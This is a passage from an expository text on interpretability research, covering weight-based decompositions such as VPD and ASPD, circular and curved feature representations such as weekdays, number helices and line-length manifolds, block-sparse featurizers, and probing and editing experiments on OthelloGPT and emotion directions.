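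The matrix alone doesn't reveal these pieces, because other pieces add up to the same table. For example, one could read "furry" and write allergies plus 0.6 units of honey, while another reads "large" and writes 0.8 units of honey. We can choose between the two versions by asking which pieces each input needs. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.6 from the honey signal and then sets negative signals to zero:

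| Pieces kept for an elephant | Original pieces: honey signal | Alternative pieces: honey signal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the one that reads "furry" | 0 | −0.17 |
| Only the other one | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Only the 0.77 gets past the next layer, where it makes the model associate elephants with honey. The allergies signal is never positive. Neither of the original pieces is therefore necessary for an elephant, and we can remove them in any combination. With the alternative pieces, we can't remove the "furry" one on its own, so at least one piece counts as necessary. The original version is the better description because it uses fewer pieces.

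Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a method on this idea. The components must add up to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. A component can span several layers. In their example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over many neurons and still be a single component, which we could remove without affecting inputs that don't involve the colour of the sky. Braun and colleagues recovered the known components of three toy models, including Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition. They rejected a neuron-by-neuron description as accurate but needlessly long, although Tigges and colleagues have since defended neurons as natural units.

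The first method required too much computation for real language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same goals by training a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for a given input, then checking those predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues replaced most of the randomness in this check with an adversarial algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They call this method VPD.

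VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that is active on the word "it". Some also described attention better than heads, its usual units. For example, two pieces accounted for attention to the preceding tokens across several heads.

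VPD also seems to avoid splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000. In comparable activation-based dictionaries, the number of entries used grew almost in proportion to the number available. The removal test explains the difference. Suppose VPD split "bear" into pieces for brown bears and polar bears, each strong enough to produce the honey signal alone. For a brown bear, it would mark the polar piece as unnecessary. But the test can leave unnecessary pieces switched on, which would double the honey signal in the output.

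However, the decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training. The opponent could also still disrupt the model's predictions by changing only supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions changed moderately, but after 320 steps they bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well a good decomposition should resist such a search.

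They also edited the model by hand. They took a piece that was active on tokens that begin an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its writing direction so that the model would continue with "o". The edit worked with limited side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, but fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed unrelated text more than the edit did. They had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces just for them.

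In their post *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A reader asked whether the approach depends on pieces being active on only a few tokens. The developers answered that it can find pieces that are active almost everywhere, such as the two for preceding tokens, but would struggle to separate many such computations in the same layer.

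Later results suggest that larger models are a problem. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to find the intruder. Guessing would give 20%:

| Model | Intruder found, VPD | Intruder found, ASPD |
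|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance. VPD also did poorly when pieces were removed to change a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's pieces had effects 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random pieces did, while the effects of removing VPD's pieces were slightly less concentrated than random. The comparison may put VPD at a disadvantage, because its developers had decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together.

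ASPD does better by using activations as well as weights. Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, as in the honey example. They train a sparse autoencoder and the pieces together, so that each piece is on exactly when its matching dictionary entry is active. In GPT-2 small, they found a piece that read features for specific news organizations, such as NBC and Fox, and passed its signal to another piece, which wrote features for news in general.

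This solution also brings back the single list that Bushnaq wanted to avoid. If the dictionary absorbed "furry" into "bear", the furry entry would not activate on bears. The piece for bears would then have to write both honey and allergies, and the decomposition would show the model's two computations as one. ASPD also leaves out VPD's removal test, which had mixed or harmful effects in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

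## Days of the week and other concepts that form curves

The dictionaries and weight components described so far work with single directions. A direction suits a feature that comes in amounts, such as danger, but the days of the week come in a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days as points around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months.

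### The geometry of a week

In this example, the days lie on a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0° and each later day 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°, further round. Each day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. The last column shows each day's projection onto a line tilted 10° from the horizontal axis.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Projection onto the tilted line |
|---|---|---|---|
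| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.05 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.81 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.96 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.48 |

Adding days is a rotation, so the end of the week requires no special rule. Adding two days rotates by 102.9°, so two days after Saturday is 257.1° + 102.9° = 360°, which is Monday again.

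Adding a fixed vector, as in the step from "king" to "queen", can't move each day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Rearranging the points wouldn't help, because seven steps must lead from Monday back to Monday, and seven identical steps can do that only if each has length zero.

A single line also loses the cyclic order. On the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62. The tilted line separates all seven days, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other line through the plane has the same problem, because the projection falls along one side of the circle and rises along the other, which mixes days from the two halves of the week. A different arrangement could put the days in order on a line from Monday to Sunday,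 but Sunday and Monday would then be at opposite ends.

A linear probe for Tuesday would still work. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Tuesday. But a researcher who found that such a probe works for each day could not tell from this that the days form a circle.

### Features that don't split into smaller ones

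The circle lies in a plane, so one could describe it as two ordinary features, one for each coordinate. Engels and colleagues needed a definition that distinguishes it from two features merely studied together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or into a mixture of cases that never occur together, as with dog breeds, where a dog is a poodle or a beagle but not both. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

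The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle depend on each other. If the horizontal one is 0.62, the vertical one has to be about 0.78 or −0.78, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The first measures how much information the two coordinates still share after the rotation that makes them most independent. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. If the days were seven exact, equally common points on a circle, a line could pass through at most two of them, so the second score would be about 29%. A continuous circle would score lower, so the score depends on whether any points lie between the days.

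Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could describe any point on a circle with two directions, but the sparsity penalty is lower if it learns many directions spread around the circle and uses one at a time. Neighbouring directions are then similar, so the researchers grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes that the points formed.

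Researchers first spotted the circles in GPT-2 small by eye. When they scored 1,000 groups of features from the model for irreducibility, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. There may not be many, or most may need more than two dimensions.

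Engels and colleagues revised the equation for the linear representation hypothesis accordingly. The activation vector is still a sum, but each feature contributes a vector from its own small subspace, such as a plane, instead of a multiple of one direction.

### Two days from Monday

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 questions about days and 144 about months:

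| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions, so having a circle is not enough to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month. They then moved the activation vector to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions, so that the position on the circle was the only information left at that word and layer about which day the question mentioned. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended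 mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

The circle from the autoencoder's dictionary worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing with the dictionary's circle put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, the dictionary's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The dictionary's circle therefore seems more stable across layers than the fitted one.

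These results are good evidence that the two models identify the day from its position on the circle, but they don't show that the models find the answer by rotating that position.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

One way a network could add by rotation comes from research on plain arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line captured part of the structure, since larger numbers lay further along it. The rest consisted of circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The circle with period 10, for example, keeps track of the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and they call the version with four circles a generalized helix:

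vector for *a* ≈ *C* × (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100))

The matrix *C* gives each of the nine numbers in the list its own direction in the network.

To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, which is the same angle as 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 100, 7 is at 25.2° and 5 is at 18°, and their sum, 43.2°, is the position of 12.

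Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation vector at that number with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a version that kept only the nine directions of greatest variation. The helix did worse on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

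Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models, seems to use the same number circles to answer calendar questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that it places months on a circle of twelve, but found that it doesn't add months by rotating around that circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

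Their evidence comes from copying parts of activation vectors between prompts. They located the subspace that holds the result at the end of the prompt, where it forms at layer 18. When they copied the part of the vector in this subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never the name of a month.

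The sum was often right even when the model's answer was wrong. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model computed 30 but failed to convert it into June. The circle of twelve that represents the answer didn't reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22–25, after the addition.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers successfully used these circles to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but had to make the circles ten times larger than normal.

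The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day that went into the calculation, which would change the answer whether the model computes it by rotation or by addition. Feucht and colleagues also studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral might use its circles differently. But their findings rule out the proposal by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circle is the unit of computation for these questions in general.

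### Is anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, that suggests the points between them also have meaning. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Chris Olah suggested testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it did, that would be a reason to treat the circle as one continuous feature instead of separate ones.

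In a similar, earlier experiment on Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that adding the words "very early" to a day moved its vector towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and found the same shifts, but the largest was only 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the day's representation halfway towards its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

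When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", its vector stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, rather than moving partway from one day to the other. The vector moved inwards along this line as the sentence became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the vectors were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. In ordinary web text, different contexts mostly moved the vectors for all seven days together, and seven separate clusters remained after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared movement.

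Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues found them only when they edited a layer near the output, where little computation remains.

The days therefore seem to be seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are themselves discrete, with no day between Monday and Tuesday, so this may not be true of other concepts that form curves. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work.

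### Counting characters on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is a better candidate for a continuous feature. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so to predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line has, even though its input consists of tokens of varying length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

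When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe still read the count accurately, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. A probe can do well on a curve that advances steadily in one direction as it twists, as a coiled spring does along its axis.

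Researchers call a curved line or surface of this kind a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation vector in those six dimensions with its average for a different count. This changed whether the model started a new line, which showed that the model uses the manifold. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

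Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that each cover part of the curve, with some overlap. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues consider the curve and the separate features both valid descriptions, but using the features splits a single quantity into many pieces, each with its own interactions to trace.

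Here the model does compute by rotation. A second curve represents the line width. Some attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so the dot product between the two is large when a certain number of characters remain in the line. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of this number, which later parts of the model compare with the length of the next word.

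### A wider sense of linear

As counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues list circles, helices, and a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They are right if the strong form says that every feature is a single direction. But a circular feature can still be linear under Olah's definition, which requires that features can be added and scaled, not that each has only one dimension.

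Every point on the ray from the centre of the circle through Wednesday has the same angle, so the whole ray can represent Wednesday, with distance from the centre giving the intensity. The plane of weekdays is then like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each angle. The model can add a weekday's vector to the vectors of other features without confusing them if the plane is nearly perpendicular to those vectors.

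Treating the whole plane as the feature also deals with the earlier problem that doubling a stored cosine changes the angle. Doubling the point (0.5, 0.87) gives (1, 1.73), and both points are at 60°.

The evidence on weekdays fits this account quite well. In GPT-2, the rebuilt points form a shape closer to a cone than a flat circle, because a third dimension reflects how strongly the feature is active. In the work of Gupta and colleagues, uncertain weekdays moved towards the centre, as expected if a shorter vector means "less definitely Monday". Gurnee and colleagues likewise interpret the distance from zero as the model's confidence in its count. Scaling a number's vector on the helix also wouldn't turn it into another number's, since no two numbers lie on the same ray, but Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test the effect of scaling.

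One known case does not fit the wider definition. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest networks stored a token's position in the sequence by the size of its vector instead of its direction.

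Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and that the first, second and third places have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes:

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part is A, so the network outputs A first. It then receives its own output as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The largest part is now B, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves (0.01, 0), so the final output is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

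The onion still combines tokens by addition, but it fails the scaling test, because a tenth of A's vector represents A one place later, not a weaker A. There is also no direction for "the second token", since every direction passes through all the layers.

To test the idea, they tried to change one token in a stored sequence, using a different method for each hypothesis about how the network stores it:

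| Size of the running vector | A separate subspace for each place | A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also works on the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network lacks them. In the small networks, however, the linear methods fail almost completely. In networks of size 64, probes designed to read the whole sequence at once also failed, even nonlinear ones. Only probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

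A lack of space probably explains the result. Representing thirty possible tokens in nine places would take 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion needs only 30. Large language models also have far more features than dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think similar representations could occur there, but they didn't test this. An onion works well for recalling a list in order but poorly for looking up an arbitrary item, which language models usually have to do. The onion result refutes the claim that networks always store features linearly, even in Olah's sense, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

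### Why curves form

Several explanations start from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April occur together as often as August and September. The paper proved that this symmetry produces circles in word embeddings.

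The four seasons make a small example. Suppose that each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The strongest pattern (eigenvector) in this table has a strength of 2.2 and gives all four seasons the same value. The next two each have a strength of 0.8. One gives spring, summer, autumn and winter the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1, 0 and −1. Using these values as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The earlier table for plants and animals was of the same kind but gave a hierarchy, so the shape depends on how the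 concepts co-occur.

The theory of Karkada and colleagues gives an open curve for years, which don't repeat. They also found that the months still formed a circle after they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects many other words, so "snow" and "beach" still reveal which months are close. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the mathematics to other symmetries, including those of a sphere, and used it to explain why language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

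*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) connects distances in the network with distances between the things represented. In their theory, the cosine similarity of two vectors can reflect the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. On the weekday circle, Monday and Sunday have a cosine similarity of 0.62 because they are one step apart in the shorter direction, even though Sunday is six days after Monday.

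Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curved representation of character counts to the network's limited space. Storing 150 counts in 150 perpendicular directions would be wasteful, but neighbouring counts on a single line would be hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. Squeezing it into so few dimensions has a side effect they call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they get further apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. Olah had suspected in 2024 that the finer bends of such a curve, which look like noise, might be needed to keep nearby values distinct.

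The statistical accounts also make it less surprising that GPT-2 arranges weekdays in a circle but can't use the circle to calculate, and that Llama adds months without using rotation. If the circle comes from which words occur together, a model will learn it whether or not it helps with arithmetic. So finding a curve is no better evidence of how a model computes than finding a direction is.

### Looking for blocks of directions

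An ordinary sparse autoencoder breaks a curve into many separate entries. Goodfire, which studies such shapes under the name "neural geometry", has developed an alternative that looks for groups of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call it a block-sparse featurizer in *Structuring Sparsity*, and assume that an activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each lying in its own small subspace.

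The method divides the dictionary into blocks of, say, two to sixteen directions. For each activation vector, the encoder computes one number for every direction. It then treats each block's numbers as a vector, keeps the few blocks whose vectors are longest, and sets the numbers in all the others to zero. The decoder adds up the directions in the remaining blocks, each multiplied by its number, and training minimizes the reconstruction error.

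If one block held the weekday circle, a result of (−0.45, 1.95) would have a length of 2 and an angle of 103°. The length is how strongly the weekday feature is present, and the angle corresponds to Wednesday. The numbers in a block can have either sign, because the ReLU that ordinary autoencoders use to set negative numbers to zero would leave only a quarter of the circle.

Fel and colleagues built three versions, the simplest of which is described above. The second makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shrinks the length of every block by a fixed amount instead of keeping a set number of blocks.

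They first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres and other known shapes. On average, the three versions recovered 93–97% of a shape's variance from a single block. An ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53% with as many directions as a block contains, even though the researchers picked its best ones for each shape. The data exactly matched the method's assumptions, so this mainly shows that the training works.

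The tests on DINOv3, an image model, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* are more informative. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so the researchers compared how many bits each block size needs to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying which 40 of 4,000 separate directions are active takes about 319 bits, while specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks of four are active takes about 78. But larger blocks require more numbers for each active block. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for sixteen dimensions effectively used about three on average. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest this may be because images show a three-dimensional world.

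Some blocks are easy to interpret. One follows the parts of an arch from its base to its top, in viaducts as well as churches. Others respond to lighting and shadow. Fel and colleagues tested these on twelve computer-generated objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, by moving an artificial sun around them. The length of one block followed the true brightness whatever the object was.

They also returned to InceptionV1, where researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. A single block represented every angle on one closed loop. Part of its variation repeated every 180° instead of every 360°, which explains an old observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version. On this view, the neurons measure one feature at different points.

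In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers moved through a block for pretzels and got pretzels with different twists and knots. They steered to activations that had occurred within the block, or to points on a map fitted to the block's manifold. This was a sensible precaution given the weekday results, because a smooth path through activation space can cross regions that the model doesn't normally use.

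These successes are all in models that process or generate images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language, where features may be hierarchical or change within a text. Blocks, like single directions, are also a hypothesis chosen in advance, and a featurizer designed to find subspaces will describe activations as subspaces. The comparison of description lengths is the best evidence so far that subspaces fit better than single directions for images.

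## Whether a model uses a direction, tested on Othello and emotions

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but can't use the circle to calculate, so a network may hold information that it doesn't use. A linear probe can't show whether the network uses the information, because the network's later layers compute their own weighted sums, which may be quite different from the probe's. Testing for use requires an intervention such as steering.

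Suppose the activation vector at an animal's name has two coordinates, one for how dangerous such animals usually are and one for how threatening this animal is in the story. A tiger asleep in a locked cage might be (0.9, 0.1). If the next layer uses only the second coordinate to predict whether people run away, a probe for the first coordinate will still be perfectly accurate, but raising that coordinate won't change the prediction.

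### What the words give away

A probe can also succeed because the input words already contain the answer. Researchers have trained linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations, and some took this as evidence that the model contains something like a map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test on the same places without a language model, giving the probe only the average of the GloVe vectors for the words in each place's name.

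| Basis of the prediction | R² for latitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Average latitude of the place's true country | 0.96 | 0 |

Llama clearly does better than GloVe, but most of its advantage comes from information about which country a place is in. The last row shows that this information alone would give a higher score than Llama's. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse on that continent than guessing the continent's average location for every place. A map should support better predictions than that, although the probes could be at fault. High probe accuracy therefore means little until we compare it with accuracy on plain word vectors.

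### Mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, turning them to the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict a legal next move in Othello. Its training data contained only sequences of moves such as "A4", with no rules or description of the board. A nonlinear probe (a small network with its own hidden layer) could recover the state of the board from OthelloGPT's activations, but linear probes did poorly. OthelloGPT therefore seemed to be a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

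Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on a different feature. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). For each square, the probe computes one score each for mine, yours and empty, and picks the highest. Accuracy varied from layer to layer:

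| Probe | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62% | 75% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 63% | 99% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 91% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 34% | 37% |

A little algebra shows why the first probe failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

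| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *c*. For the two black cases this gives *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which average *c*. The two white cases also average *c*, so no cut-off can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A nonlinear probe can separate them because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*. A linear probe can still recognize empty squares. If it did that perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be about 73% accurate over a whole game, which is close to the 75% in the table.

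The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" suit the network's task better than "black" and "white", the labels people naturally use for the discs. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a network that stores the square of the distance between two objects because the formula for gravity uses it. The network would represent squared distance linearly, so its representation of distance itself would be nonlinear. Lee and colleagues also cite Othello to show that the choice of feature can decide whether a representation looks linear.

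This lesson could also make the strong form impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that researchers haven't yet found the right feature. In Othello, the new feature is convincing because other evidence supports the probe's results. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves, which is how one would expect a network to compute which discs belong to which player. The new feature also gave researchers a simple way to change the network's predictions.

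### Editing the board

To flip a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

new activation vector = old activation vector + α × direction

They then checked whether OthelloGPT predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten most likely predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. They did this for 1,000 positions:

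| Edit | Errors without editing | Errors after nonlinear editing | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The original study's nonlinear method adjusts the activations in repeated small steps guided by the nonlinear probe. Adding one direction worked at least as well. This result is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, because the output had to change to match the legal moves for a different board. An edit that merely damaged the network would be very unlikely to do that.

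But the edits worked only when they covered enough layers. One possible reason is that later layers can still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit. Another is that the network partly compensates for the edit. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature.

A linear description also helped Nanda and colleagues trace where information comes from. The residual stream is a sum, so they could calculate each part's contribution to a reading separately. They found that the first layer's attention heads mark a square as played by writing almost the opposite of that square's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. They also found an unexpected direction for discs that had just flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors on the corresponding altered board from 1.69 to 0.49.

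OthelloGPT's representation of the board only partly explains its play. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board correctly. It may use a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so an intervention can show that a network uses a feature without showing that it uses only that feature.

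*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. All of them learned the layout of the board, which the researchers could recover with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. But unlike most of the features people care about in language models, Othello has exact rules and a board that researchers can reconstruct from the moves.

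### Finding a direction for desperation

Emotions are a harder case. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels it. They told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

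The researchers recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged it over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction was then a difference of averages, much like the danger direction in word vectors:

desperate direction = average over desperate stories − average over the stories for all emotions

Finally, they removed the main directions along which the model's activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

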